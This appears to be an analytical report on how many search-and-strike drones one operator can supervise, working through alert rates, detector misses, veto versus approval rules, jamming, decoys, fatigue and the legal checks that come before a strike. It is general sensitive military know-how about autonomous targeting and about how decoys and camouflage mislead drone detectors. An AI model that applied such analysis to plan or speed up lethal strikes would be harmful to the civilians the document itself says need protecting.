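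Group commands let one operator supervise more drones, but how many more depends on how often individual drones still need attention. Suppose one 20-second command keeps 20 drones busy for ten minutes. If nothing goes wrong, the operator is busy about 3% of the time. If each drone also needs 20 seconds of individual help once in those ten minutes, that rises to 70%. If each needs help twice, the operator has 820 seconds of work every 600 seconds and can't keep up.

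## Applying the models to drones that detect targets onboard

One group command can send 20 drones to search, but the operator still has to review what each one finds. For drones with onboard detection, neglect time therefore becomes the time a drone searches between alerts, and interaction time becomes the time the operator takes to review an alert.

Onboard target detection changes what neglect time depends on. A robot in a maze needs help because it is stuck or has run out of waypoints. A drone that is working normally may still send an alert because its software has found a target or mistaken a bush for one. The time between alerts depends on how many targets are on the ground and how often the detector is wrong, so the same drone can have a much shorter neglect time over a busy road than over an empty field.

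### What is left for the operator

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, describe drone supervision as a set of nested control loops. In each loop, a person or a computer keeps checking the drone and correcting it. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft flying, the next one steers it along its route, and the outermost covers the mission and the sensors. A separate loop monitors the drone's systems. The last column of this table applies the scheme to a drone with an autopilot and onboard detection:

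| Loop | Work without automation | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | Keeping the aircraft stable | Almost none |
| Navigation | Reaching waypoints on time, avoiding threats and no-fly zones | Changing the route when plans change |
| Mission and sensors | Watching the images and deciding what to do | Reviewing alerts and deciding what to do |
| System health | Checking that everything works | The same, plus checking that the detector works |

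If an inner loop fails, the loops around it fail too. An operator who has to fly a drone by hand has little attention left for its route, let alone its images. Onboard detection automates only the search through the images, which is one part of the outermost loop.

Cummings and colleagues compared the most vehicles that one person controlled effectively in each of nine experiments. All nine automated the innermost control loop. With no further help, one person managed a single drone, and adding either automated navigation or automatic alerts raised this to two. Operators managed four or five when they had some help with navigation and software that proposed actions for them to approve. The experiments with eight and twelve vehicles involved one-way weapons that navigated by themselves, and operators had little time for anything beyond high-level instructions.

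So alerts alone do not free an operator who still has to navigate. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, all the experiments used simulators, and Cummings and colleagues assigned the levels of automation after the experiments.

### From alerts to a number of drones

As an illustration, take an imaginary drone that passes four targets in every hour of searching. It reports three of them and adds 12 false alarms, which makes 15 alerts an hour, or one every 240 seconds. After each alert, the drone circles over its find until the operator has decided. If a review takes 20 seconds:

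fan-out = 240 ÷ 20 + 1 = 13

If the drone instead kept searching during the review, the 240 seconds between alerts would include the review, and the operator could supervise only 12 drones.

A 20-second review is plausible if the operator can see at a glance what the detector has found. But onboard detection saves radio capacity by sending very little. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) tests a search-and-rescue system in which the drone sends the 16 most promising spots in each frame as small square crops. When the drone is 100 meters up, a person in one of these crops may cover only a few pixels.

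An operator who gets a still image without context may have to check the map, ask for a wider view or send the drone around again. If this lengthens the average review to 60 seconds, fan-out falls from 13 to 5, even though the drone and its detector are the same.

Faster reviews can also raise fan-out more than fewer false alarms do. Halving the false alarms to six an hour raises fan-out from 13 to 21, whereas halving the review time to ten seconds raises it to 25. A designer might shorten reviews by having the drones send a wider image or a short clip with each alert, though this would use more data.

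The figure of 13 drones also depends on the operator doing nothing but reviewing alerts. Xu and colleagues' inspection drones each needed about 340 seconds of attention an hour for takeoffs, rerouting and manual control. If the hypothetical drones needed that much attention in addition to alert review, one operator could supervise about six.

### Why a worse detector can look better

A detector scores every possible target and sends an alert if the score is above an alert threshold. Suppose an engineer raises this threshold so that the imaginary drone reports only two of the four targets and sends three false alarms. It now sends five alerts an hour, one every 720 seconds, and fan-out rises to 720/20 + 1 = 37.

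By this calculation, one operator can supervise almost three times as many drones, but each drone now misses two targets an hour instead of one. The formula gives a higher number because a missed target doesn't trigger an alert, so every miss lengthens the time between alerts. In the maze experiments, a robot that failed usually stopped or drove the wrong way, and the measurements recorded it. A drone that flies over a target without detecting it keeps searching as before, so the same measurements would not record the miss.

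*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three types of detector on aerial search-and-rescue photographs edited to imitate smoke, rain, glare and other conditions. In clear images, the detectors found between 75% and 89% of the people. In images darkened to the level of a dim dusk, all three found nobody. One detector also found only 2 of 759 people in real night images, but these showed city scenes unlike its training data, which may explain part of the failure.

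A drone with such a detector would send no alerts at dusk, so its neglect time and fan-out would be unlimited, however many people were on the ground. As Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out, the operator can't distinguish an image in which the detector has failed from one that is empty. They suggest measuring light levels onboard and warning the operator when it is too dark for the detector. The operator could then use these warnings to monitor the drone's health.

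The same problem affects some measures of how well robots ask for help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) reports progress per alert, which is the area a robot explores divided by the number of alerts it sends. This works for exploration, where a stuck robot covers no new ground. But a search drone whose detector misses targets can still cover a lot of ground and send few alerts, so the measure would have to count targets found instead of area explored.

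### Counting the misses

The definition of neglect time already provides a fix, because it requires a threshold for acceptable performance. For a search drone, performance has to be measured as the share of targets it finds out of all those it passes, including those that produce no alert.

Suppose a commander requires the drones to find at least 70% of the targets they pass. With the lower alert threshold, the imaginary drone finds 75%, so its fan-out is still 13. With the higher threshold, it finds only 50%, so it is below the requirement from the moment the operator turns away. Its neglect time is therefore zero, and the fan-out of 37 is invalid.

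The operator could try to raise the share of targets found from 50% to 70% by watching the drone's video. This requires catching two fifths of the targets the detector misses. Even an operator who spots every one of them while watching would have to watch for 288 of every 720 seconds of searching. With the 20-second review, each drone then takes up 308 seconds of the operator's time in every 740, which reduces fan-out from 37 to 2.4.

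This correction makes measurement harder because the drone's log lists only what the detector reported. Testers have to place targets on a test range and count how many the drone passes without an alert. The range also has to resemble the places where the drones will fly, because a detector that finds 75% of vehicles parked in the open may find far fewer under trees.

A high alert threshold can still be reasonable if drones are plentiful. If all 37 drones flew over everything twice, they would cover as much ground as 18 drones flying over it once. Each pass would find half of the targets. If the misses on the two passes were unrelated, the second would find half of the remainder, for a total of 75%. The operator would then match the 13-drone team's detection rate over a larger area.

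However, a detector often misses the same target again for the same reason. In Venkat and Anjali's test flights, the best detector setup ranked a walking person in red among its 16 most promising spots in 92% of samples from 117 meters. When someone in earth-colored clothes stayed still, whether in the open, beside a tree or partly under branches, no setup ranked them in its top 16 in more than 7.5% of samples from 60 meters or higher. A second pass with the same camera and detector would probably miss that person too.

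A better detector can reduce misses without adding false alarms, which moving the alert threshold can't do. Venkat and Anjali had a larger model on the ground re-score the 16 crops from each frame. In their main test on photographs of mountain terrain, this raised the share of people found from 45% to 54%, with no clear change in the number of false detections.

Software can also learn from the alerts an operator dismisses. *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* (2018) describes this as a way to suppress unwanted alarms, and warns that adjusting an alarm threshold may suppress rare true alarms. Learning from dismissals carries a similar risk, because if a search drone's operator mistakenly dismisses a camouflaged vehicle, the software may hide the next one.

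### Building false alarms into fan-out

In *Experimenting False Alarm Demand for Human Robot Interactions in Humanoid Soccer Robots*, Elara, Wijesoma and colleagues (2009), a group in Singapore, extended the neglect tolerance model to situations where both false positives and false negatives are common. They introduced "false alarm demand" to measure the effect of false alarms, which they define as mistaken interactions between a person and a robot. This definition is broader than a detector's false alarms.

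The extended neglect tolerance model was tested on real and simulated humanoid soccer robots, which people either steered directly or sent from point to point. It estimated the robots' performance better than the original model when there were many false alarms. *Validating extended neglect tolerance model for human robot interactions* (Mohan, Wijesoma and colleagues, 2010) reports a further test with two tasks of different difficulty, in which the harder task produced more false alarm demand and worse performance.

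The group then redefined fan-out to include the extra demand. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Elara, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) reports that the predicted fan-out dropped significantly in every experiment, with real and virtual robots and at both levels of autonomy. It should also drop for drones, but how much depends on the detector and the terrain.

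The imaginary drone with the lower alert threshold reports three real targets and 12 false alarms each hour. If a planner counted only the real targets, the time between alerts would be 1,200 seconds and fan-out would be 61. Including the false alarms lowers fan-out to 13. The operator spends four fifths of the review time on false alarms.

However, counting false alarms does not correct for missed targets. The drone raises fewer false alarms with the higher alert threshold, so a formula that adjusts only for false alarms would still rate that setting higher. The share of targets found has to be included separately, as part of the performance threshold.

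### False alarms in recent aerial detectors

A drone can produce considerably more or fewer false alarms when it flies somewhere new. Venkat and Anjali set a standard detector's alert threshold at one location to produce a chosen number of false detections per image. At new locations, the detector produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many. If the imaginary drone's 12 false alarms an hour rose by the same factors and it still reported three targets, fan-out would fall from 13 to between 5.1 and 8.7.

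Weather and light also affect how well onboard detectors work. In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's tests, strong glare raised one detector's false positives from 33 to 655 on the same set of images and lowered the share of people it found from 88% to 63%. An operator would therefore have had many more alerts to review and fewer real targets among them.

With the ground model, Venkat and Anjali's system produced 0.64 false detections per frame, or about 77 a minute if it processes two frames a second. Many of these may come from the same rock as the drone flies over it, so each one need not be a separate alert. To reach the 12 false alarms an hour in the example, software would have to combine nearly 400 false detections into each alert, or discard most of them.

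*UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes a reconnaissance system with up to five drones. One sentence from the operator produced routes for all the drones, but a mission returned a median of 37 images to inspect. At 20 seconds each, inspecting them would take more than 12 minutes. The researchers suggest grouping neighboring images into one report and ranking the reports by score, so the operator reviews the most likely ones first. Grouping can shorten the work without hiding anything, as long as the software does not merge two different incidents.

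Precision, the share of reported images that showed the incident, ranged from 57% for wildfires to 95% for oil spills. In six missions, a drone flew over the incident but the software did not report it.

Vehicles on a road are easier to detect than people in a forest. *UAV-Based Intelligent Traffic Surveillance System* (2025) reports that a drone flying at a steady altitude found 89.2% of the vehicles, with a precision of 91.8%. Venkat and Anjali cite a 2026 set of photographs from a police search over forest, on which programs that look for unusual colors had a precision below 3.5%.

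The following calculation shows how much precision matters. It assumes that a drone reports three real targets an hour, that every reported image is a separate alert and that each review takes 20 seconds:

| Precision | Source of the precision | Alerts per hour | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Oil spills, *UAV-SwarmAgent* | 3.2 | 58 |
| 57% | Wildfires, *UAV-SwarmAgent* | 5.3 | 35 |
| 20% | Imaginary drone | 15 | 13 |
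| 3.5% | Forest search | 86 | 3 |

Precision also depends on how common the targets are. If the imaginary drone passed one target every ten hours instead of four an hour, its precision would fall from 20% to less than 1%, but its 12 false alarms an hour would keep the operator almost as busy as before. A planner therefore needs the number of false alarms per hour over similar ground, because a precision figure measured where targets are common can lead the planner to greatly underestimate the workload.

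Good results on standard test images don't guarantee that a detector will work well in the field, either. Venkat and Anjali describe how Manzini and Murphy applied a detector with a precision of 79% on such images to 18,759 frames from a real search for a missing woman. The detector produced no useful lead, labeled rocks and bushes as people, and missed members of the search team.

Low false-alarm rates are possible in the field under narrower conditions. Another drone, which combined thermal images from several positions to see through foliage, found 38 of 42 hidden people with one false alert. But it flew at about one meter per second and covered only six hectares in eight flights. The basic formula implies that one operator could supervise many such drones, and the operator might need many to search a large area in time.

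### When the operator answers too late

The detector determines how many alerts reach the operator. The consequences of a delay in answering them depend on whether the drone must wait for approval or may act once a veto period ends, such as the 30 seconds in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment.

With the lower alert threshold, ten of the imaginary drones behave like the ten drones in the earlier queue example, where about a third of requests waited more than 30 seconds. If the operator has 30 seconds to veto, about a third of reviews therefore start too late, and 56% of all reviews finish too late. Even if the operator opened every alert immediately, 22% of reviews would finish too late, because some take much longer than the 20-second average.

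The ten drones send about 125 alerts an hour, 25 for real targets and 100 for false alarms. The veto rule would let them act on about 56 of the false alarms each hour before the operator had finished checking them, including 33 that the operator had not opened. This would waste some battery if the action is to fly closer and take another picture, but if the action is a strike, the drones would attack dozens of things an hour that are not targets.

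Under the approval rule, none of these actions happens without the operator's decision, but real targets may escape. If every target moves out of view 30 seconds after the alert, about 14 of the 25 escape before the operator has decided. A late review therefore does little harm under approval if the alarm is false, while under a veto it may do none if the target is real.

The alert threshold that suits one rule may not suit the other. With the higher threshold, ten drones under a veto would act on only about 9 false alarms an hour before the operator had finished checking, compared with 56. Under approval, the better threshold depends on the size of the team. This table shows the share of all targets that the drones report and the operator finishes reviewing within 30 seconds:

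| | Lower alert threshold | Higher alert threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Basic fan-out | 13 | 37 |
| Found in time with 4 drones | 52% | 37% |
| Found in time with 10 drones | 33% | 34% |

With four drones, a more sensitive alert setting finds more targets because the operator has time to deal with the extra false alarms. With ten, the false alarms delay the operator's response to so many real targets that the advantage disappears. An engineer who sets the alert threshold while testing one drone may therefore choose one that works poorly for a fleet.

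These figures also give a fan-out that accounts for both misses and delays. If the commander requires the team to find half of all targets in time, one operator can supervise four drones with the lower alert threshold, compared with 13 in the basic result, since five would find only 49%. With the higher threshold, even a single drone finds only 39% in time, so the fan-out falls from 37 to zero.

In the experiments that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared, operators could supervise more vehicles when the software could act without approval. They still consider it dangerous to give operators only a veto in uncertain military situations, because people may come to rely on the software and stop checking it. They cite the US Army's Patriot air defense system, whose operators had about 15 seconds to veto an engagement. During the Iraq war, it shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing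 three people. Its displays were confusing and often wrong, and its operators lacked training.

In some experiments, operators have performed better when they had to approve each action than when they could only veto it. Ruff and colleagues found this for people controlling up to four drones, who also knew more about the situation when their approval was required. But requiring approval doesn't ensure that people check each proposal. In an experiment by Dunlap and colleagues, operators got used to accepting proposals that were usually correct, and their drones attacked more things that were not targets.

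False alarms can have the opposite effect. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Characterizing Human Performance*, analysts who see many false alarms develop a bias toward deciding there is no threat. An operator who dismisses one in ten real alerts reduces the share of targets found by the imaginary drone from 75% to 67.5%, which is below the commander's 70% requirement even if no target escapes during the wait.

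Both habits raise the calculated fan-out by making reviews faster. At five seconds per review, the formula gives 49 drones instead of 13, whether the operator has become more skilled or has stopped looking. Apart from any legal requirements for a review before a strike, a measured review time is useful only with an error rate. Whoever measures that rate has to mix known targets and known false alarms into the alerts and record how often the operator decides wrongly.

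## Where combat breaks the timing assumptions

The queue calculation assumes that drones send alerts independently, average times stay the same, the fleet stays the same size, and the operator is always reachable and never tires. Combat can break all of these assumptions, usually in ways that make the calculated fan-out too high.

### Alerts that arrive together

Ten drones searching along one road may all detect the same column of vehicles within seconds. If each review takes 20 seconds, the operator opens the first alert immediately, the second after 20 seconds and the tenth after 180. The average wait is 90 seconds, compared with 26 seconds when ten drones' alerts arrive at random.

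If all ten drones sent an alert together once every 286 seconds, reviews would take up 70% of the operator's time, the same as if the alerts arrived at random. But if the operator has to open every alert within 30 seconds, they would open only two of the ten in time, so one person could supervise only two drones that are likely to see the same things at the same time.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had a similar problem during a power outage in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests caused a backlog and delayed the answers.

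Waymo's (2026) filing to the California regulator describes how quickly this happened. Some traffic lights were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level, and less than an hour later the company suspended its service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That total includes stops for other reasons, such as traffic jams, so it overstates the effect of the backlog.

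The confirmation requests dated from Waymo's early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. They became a problem when many cars sent them for the same reason. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. A comparable test for a drone fleet would trigger many alerts at once.

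A single robot can also cause a burst. In the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge in September 2021, each team's robots had an hour to find 40 objects in an underground course, and only one person could direct them. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes how the winning team had set its gas alarm to half the official concentration to notice leaks from farther away. As one robot approached a leak, it sent a new report whenever it updated its estimate of the leak's position, sending 30 in five minutes.

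The reports joined a first-come, first-served queue, which the supervisor had to work through while also directing the robots. The supervisor scored no points between the 15th and 33rd minutes. Spread over the robot's 50 minutes in the course, 30 reports would average only one every 100 seconds, so an average doesn't show this kind of burst even when only one robot is involved.

### Decoys and camouflage

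A neglect time measured in a trial applies in the field only if the drones meet similar surroundings there, and an enemy has good reason to change those surroundings. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026) reports that Russia uses inexpensive inflatable decoys of aircraft, tanks and air defense systems, some of them from China. Brüggmann's *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (2026) reports that the Chinese deliveries are growing and that the decoys are used to attract Ukrainian drones.

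Russian forces have also begun setting up fake firing positions along roads in occupied territory, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026). The Ukrainian news agency UNN reports in *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ* (2026) that the aim is to distract drones that use machine vision.

Suppose the imaginary drone with a fan-out of 13 also reports ten decoys an hour. It now sends 25 alerts an hour instead of 15, or one every 144 seconds, and fan-out falls to 144/20 + 1 = 8.2. A good decoy also takes longer to dismiss than a bush because it is built to look like a target. If the average review lengthens from 20 to 40 seconds, fan-out falls to 144/40 + 1 = 4.6.

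Camouflage raises the calculated fan-out, just as a less sensitive detector does. If the drone passes four real targets and no decoys each hour, and better camouflage nets reduce the number it reports from three to one, its fan-out rises to 14.8 while the share of targets found drops from 75% to 25%.

An enemy can combine decoys with concealment. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* reports that Russian troops place clearly visible dummy launchers near much better hidden real ones. The dummy produces an alert and the real launcher may not, so the operator spends review time on the wrong object. A planner who sees the usual number of alerts might not realize anything has changed.

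These reports document the decoys but do not measure how much operator time the decoys take up. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, argues that even a decoy that an analyst or classifier rejects will first use up some of their attention, but he calls this a hypothesis that nobody has demonstrated in battle. Maurin served in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

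Maurin also notes that a system trained on confirmed examples will recognize a known decoy. The time between alerts may therefore fall when a new decoy appears and rise again after engineers retrain the detector, until the next decoy arrives. A fan-out measured before or after the retraining would soon be out of date.

Many manufacturers cannot measure neglect tolerance under realistic conditions. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* that most commercial firms lack access to ranges where they can test their products under the conditions they might face in the field. Times measured on an ordinary range are likely to be too favorable.

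### When the link is down

The formulas allow for an operator who is busy or has not noticed a request. Under jamming, the operator may be free and attentive, but the drone cannot send a request and the operator cannot stop it. In *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025), a Ukrainian drone trainer interviewed for the piece describes a cat-and-mouse game over radio frequencies in which operators exploit momentary gaps in the jamming. A link may therefore drop and return many times during a mission.

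What happens during an interruption depends on what the drone's designers or operator told it to do beforehand. Suppose ten drones lose contact for ten minutes. While searching, each finds something to report every 240 seconds on average, and it does not stop to wait for a review:

| Preset response | During the interruption | When the link returns |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The drone flies back toward its last good signal | Few new alerts, but part of the area remains unsearched |
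| Loiter | The drone circles and drains its battery | No new alerts, but ten minutes of searching are lost |
| Continue | The drone keeps searching and stores its alerts | About 25 alerts from the ten drones, up to ten minutes old |

With the first two responses, useful work stops when the link fails, however capable the drone is. If drones lose contact after two minutes on average, a neglect time of four minutes is an overestimate. With the third response, the drone can keep working, but nobody can correct it if it searches the wrong place or its detector fails.

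The stored alerts then arrive together. Reviewing 25 of them takes 500 seconds, so they wait four minutes on average, even if the operator ignores all new alerts. They were already five minutes old on average when the link returned, so the operator typically sees an alert nine minutes after it was generated. By then, a vehicle driving at 36 kilometers per hour would be more than five kilometers away.

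Meanwhile, the ten drones keep sending new alerts, one every 24 seconds. Each takes 20 seconds to review, which leaves the operator four seconds in every 24 for the backlog. Clearing 500 seconds of extra work at that rate takes 50 minutes. If the jamming returns within the hour, the operator may never catch up.

Teams in the Subterranean Challenge had to preset their robots' responses because rock blocked radio signals. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) describes the rule used by Team MARBLE, which finished third. A robot returned to radio range once it had three unreported finds, or had explored for five minutes with at least one. This roughly limited how many stored reports each robot could deliver at once.

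Team CERBERUS gave its robots a time budget instead. A robot could explore out of contact for 5 to 13 minutes and then had to come back, which took about as long again. The team thought these short trips were better than one long mission, although they gave the supervisor slightly more work. On a practice day when the team forbade its robots to leave radio range, the robots explored less ground than the day before and scored six points instead of seven. The team had changed other settings too, so the lower score may have had several causes.

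Losing the link also removes a safeguard against missed targets. Team MARBLE's supervisor could watch video from some robots and used it to score five objects that the onboard detectors had missed, almost half of the 11 the team scored from images. The detectors missed another six objects that robots had passed. Three were in places where the robots could not communicate. Information about the other three reached the supervisor, who was too busy to notice it.

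Dead zones in a cave don't move, so a robot that walks back the way it came will regain contact. In combat, a jammer can move or start transmitting behind a drone, so the return rule may not restore the link. Targets in combat, unlike the objects in the cave, can also move away while a robot goes back to report them.

Designers of military systems are working on drones that can continue without waiting for an operator's commands. InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026) reports on an Oklahoma trial of such software by the American company Shield AI, relying on the company's own description. One drone relayed messages between the ground station and faster attack drones, and the software changed their routes and reassigned targets in flight without human help. A relay can keep the operator in contact, but if the enemy destroys it, every drone that depends on it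 may lose contact at the same time.

The preset response must also cover finds that need a decision. A drone that requires approval cannot act on a find until the link returns. One that may act unless the operator vetoes it within 30 seconds will always act, because no veto can reach it. The operator then influences the drone through limits set before takeoff. For example, a Swedish drone that chose and struck its own target relied on a human-drawn map (Amir, 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*).

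### Losing and gaining drones

A fan-out estimate describes a team of fixed size. In the queue model, losing drones immediately makes the operator's job easier. If an enemy shoots down four of ten drones, the average wait falls from 26 seconds to 10. But the model leaves out the work the loss creates, such as finding out what happened and reassigning the lost drones' search areas.

Handling losses can take more of the operator's time than having fewer drones saves. Suppose the fleet loses one drone every ten minutes and a replacement takes off each time. If the operator needs a minute to deal with each loss and assign the replacement its task, that takes 10% of their time, more than the 7% that each drone in a team of ten normally requires.

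Losses can also come close together. Team MARBLE lost two of its four robots within three minutes, one to a hardware fault and the other to a fall on wet rock. When the second one fell, the supervisor had just begun steering another robot toward a flight of stairs. That attempt lasted 200 seconds and failed because the connection kept dropping out.

In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to changes in the number of drones. They recruited 34 people online to watch seven-second clips of simulated drones flying across a map. Each drone was red, blue, green or yellow. One drone disappeared during each clip, and the viewer then had to name its color and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

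The number of drones changed between clips. Sixteen people saw swarms of 4 to 20 drones that grew or shrank by two at a time, and the other 18 saw swarms of 8 to 24 that changed by 4 to 16. Both groups also saw baseline clips in which the number stayed the same.

People generally rated their workload at or above the baseline for the new swarm size after the swarm had lost two drones, and at or below it after the swarm had gained two. Changes of four produced a similar but less consistent pattern, which disappeared with changes of eight or more. Hunt and colleagues interpret this as leftover workload after a small loss, gradual adjustment after a small gain, and a kind of mental reset after a large change.

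Small changes had no clear effect on accuracy. With changes of eight or more, people were less accurate after an increase and more accurate after a decrease than at the same swarm size without a change. An operator who suddenly receives eight more drones may therefore perform worse at first than expected from a fan-out measured with a steady team. An operator who loses two drones may not feel immediate relief, but the experiment gives little reason to expect worse performance.

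The evidence on workload is modest. Viewers may have chosen a rating close to their previous one, which would produce the same pattern after small changes. The task was also very limited, since viewers did not control the drones, answer alerts or decide what to do about a loss. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could often report a missing drone automatically, and that a real operator would spend more time assigning tasks and solving new problems.

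They suggest that designers add drones in small steps where possible. A commander can do this when sending reinforcements, but the enemy decides how many drones to shoot down at once.

### Tired operators under fire

Most estimates of fan-out come from short sessions with people who are safe and reasonably rested. Xu and colleagues tested pilots for seven minutes at a time, and even Cummings and Mitchell's sessions lasted only half an hour. Neither experiment can show how many drones a person could supervise in the tenth hour of a shift.

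There is little direct evidence on fatigue. Hunt and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that performance may improve with swarm size up to a point and then decline as operators tire, but they did not test this. Team MARBLE practiced full missions partly to prepare its supervisor for the stress. Its final run put the supervisor under "immense pressure," but it lasted only an hour and did not involve combat.

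If fatigue slows an operator's reviews from 20 seconds to 30 seconds each, fan-out under the basic formula falls from 13 to 9. In the ten-drone queue, utilization rises from 70% to 88% and the average wait from 26 seconds to 72. The wait almost triples because the operator has much less free time to catch up.

Fatigue and fear could also shorten reviews by making the operator check less carefully, so review times measured under stress need to be reported with an error rate.

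An operator near the front may also have other urgent work. In Maurin's account of Pokrovsk, people in the command post watched a drone's thermal images, made fake radio calls to mislead the Russians and organized the evacuation of survivors. A formula based on neglect and interaction times does not subtract the time such jobs take away from the drones.

Danger can also interrupt supervision altogether. If all ten drones are searching when their operator has to take cover for two minutes, about four will have sent an alert by the time the operator returns. A short jamming attack would have the same effect, except that here the drones' link still works, so they may not switch to their preset response.

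### Ranking alerts, spacing drones and adding people

Some of these problems have partial remedies. The table compares several for the ten drones that detect a column at once, assuming that two of the ten alerts show real targets and eight are false alarms:

| Arrangement | Average wait for all alerts | Average wait for real targets | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator, random order | 90 s | 90 s | 180 s |
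| Software ranks the real targets first | 90 s | 10 s | 180 s |
| Decoys make it rank them last | 90 s | 170 s | 180 s |
| Drones arrive 20 seconds apart | 0 s | 0 s | 0 s |
| Two operators from the start | 40 s | 40 s | 80 s |
| Second operator joins after 40 seconds | 58 s | 58 s | 100 s |

Automatic ranking changes which alerts wait but does not reduce the operator's total work. It helps a great deal if the false alarms look less convincing than the targets. It can do harm against good decoys, because an object built to attract attention may get the highest score.

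Software can also reduce the number of requests. In *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction*, Raeissi and Farinelli (2018) simulated five water-monitoring boats that learned when to ask for help and when to try alone. A boat with a low battery would probably fail without help, while one at risk of losing its connection would usually manage. The boats' choices also depended on how many others were waiting, and they spent up to 68% less time idle than when they always joined a first-come, first-served queue.

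Failures in this simulation only added time, whereas a drone that does not request help may lose a target or be shot down. Raeissi and Farinelli also assumed that two problems would practically never occur at once, so each boat could check earlier requests before deciding whether to join the queue. If ten drones detect a column simultaneously, they may all find the queue empty and join it.

Combining requests with the same cause is often better. Team MARBLE's software merged reports of the same kind of object if they were within three meters of each other, and it displayed repeated finds in gray so that new ones stood out. Of the 21 image reports the team's supervisor received, 5 were repeats and 10 were false alarms. Merging by position is harder for a moving column of vehicles, since a truck at 36 kilometers per hour covers three meters in 0.3 seconds.

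Waymo's fixes follow the same idea. The company can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer confirmation requests, and a sudden rise in requests alerts its staff. Similarly, a drone operator could make one decision about a whole column. This would save nine reviews, but a mistake would apply to everything in the column, including any ambulance that happened to be in it.

Staggered search patterns prevent some bursts from forming. If the drones reach the road 20 seconds apart and each review takes 20 seconds, no drone has to wait for the operator. The last drone then arrives three minutes after the first. This delay hardly matters if all the drones find the same column, but it slows the search if each would have found something different. Staggering does not help with decoys or with alerts that pile up during jamming.

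Another approach is to have people take over some of the load or to give each person fewer drones. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo's *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* compared 16 people working alone with 16 pairs in a simulated search for explosives. In the harder version, each person or pair had six bomb-sniffing robots and eight minesweeping robots. Participants also had to answer a commander's questions.

In this version, people working alone found an average of 28 mines in 20 minutes, while pairs found about 30 between them. But each member of a pair answered 42% more of the commander's questions and reported less time pressure. The second person therefore added little output but a good deal of spare capacity. Pairs found few extra mines partly because the easiest ones, near the doors of buildings, soon ran out. Pairs in which one person concentrated on the mines found more than other pairs.

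Whetten and colleagues then simulated an operator who could supervise ten robots according to the basic formula. The team performed best when the operator had only five robots and was free half the time, because the operator could then help robots before their performance fell to the threshold. Two operators with five robots each also outperformed one with ten, even after a 20% deduction for communication.

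The 50% figure depends on the simulation's settings and is not a general rule. The model assumed that performance rises and falls linearly and that operators do not make mistakes or lose time when switching between robots. It also left out sudden bursts of requests, when spare capacity is probably most useful.

One operator with ten drones, for example, needs 50 minutes to clear the backlog of alerts after jamming. Two operators sharing the reviews need about seven minutes. One operator with five drones also needs about seven, because five drones store half as many alerts and leave more time to review them.

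A second operator who only helps during peaks would be idle for much of the mission, which reduces the labor savings from a high fan-out. Several teams could share one reserve operator, but only if their peaks come at different times. A large attack or a powerful jammer may affect all the teams at once, as when one blackout overloaded the remote staff who served Waymo's whole fleet.

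## Deciding on a strike: how short an interaction can be

In the basic formula, shortening each interaction raises fan-out, and this should require less labor than adding operators. For the imaginary drone, cutting the review from 20 seconds to 5 raised the calculated fan-out from 13 to 49. But if a review can end in a strike, the operator has to establish certain things before deciding, and some of them take time however good the interface is.

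### What the operator has to judge

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and take feasible precautions to spare civilians. They must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A drone operator therefore has to identify what the software has found, check for civilians in and around it, and weigh the likely harm to them against the military value of the strike.

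Identifying a tank in an open field can be quick, but an identification can be wrong even when several sources agree. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon during a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

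Ramos thinks software might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, but wants a person to make the decision. The story doesn't settle whether a person should decide, since a person made this mistake with far more information than a drone operator gets from a small image. But it shows why an operator may need time to look for evidence against the first impression.

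How long it takes to check for civilians depends partly on what happens on the ground. In one of Ramos' examples, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. A still image may not show which, while a minute of watching might. An operator who wants to know whether a family has left a house has to watch until they come out. A better display can bring up the right camera sooner, but it can't shorten the time the operator then has to spend watching.

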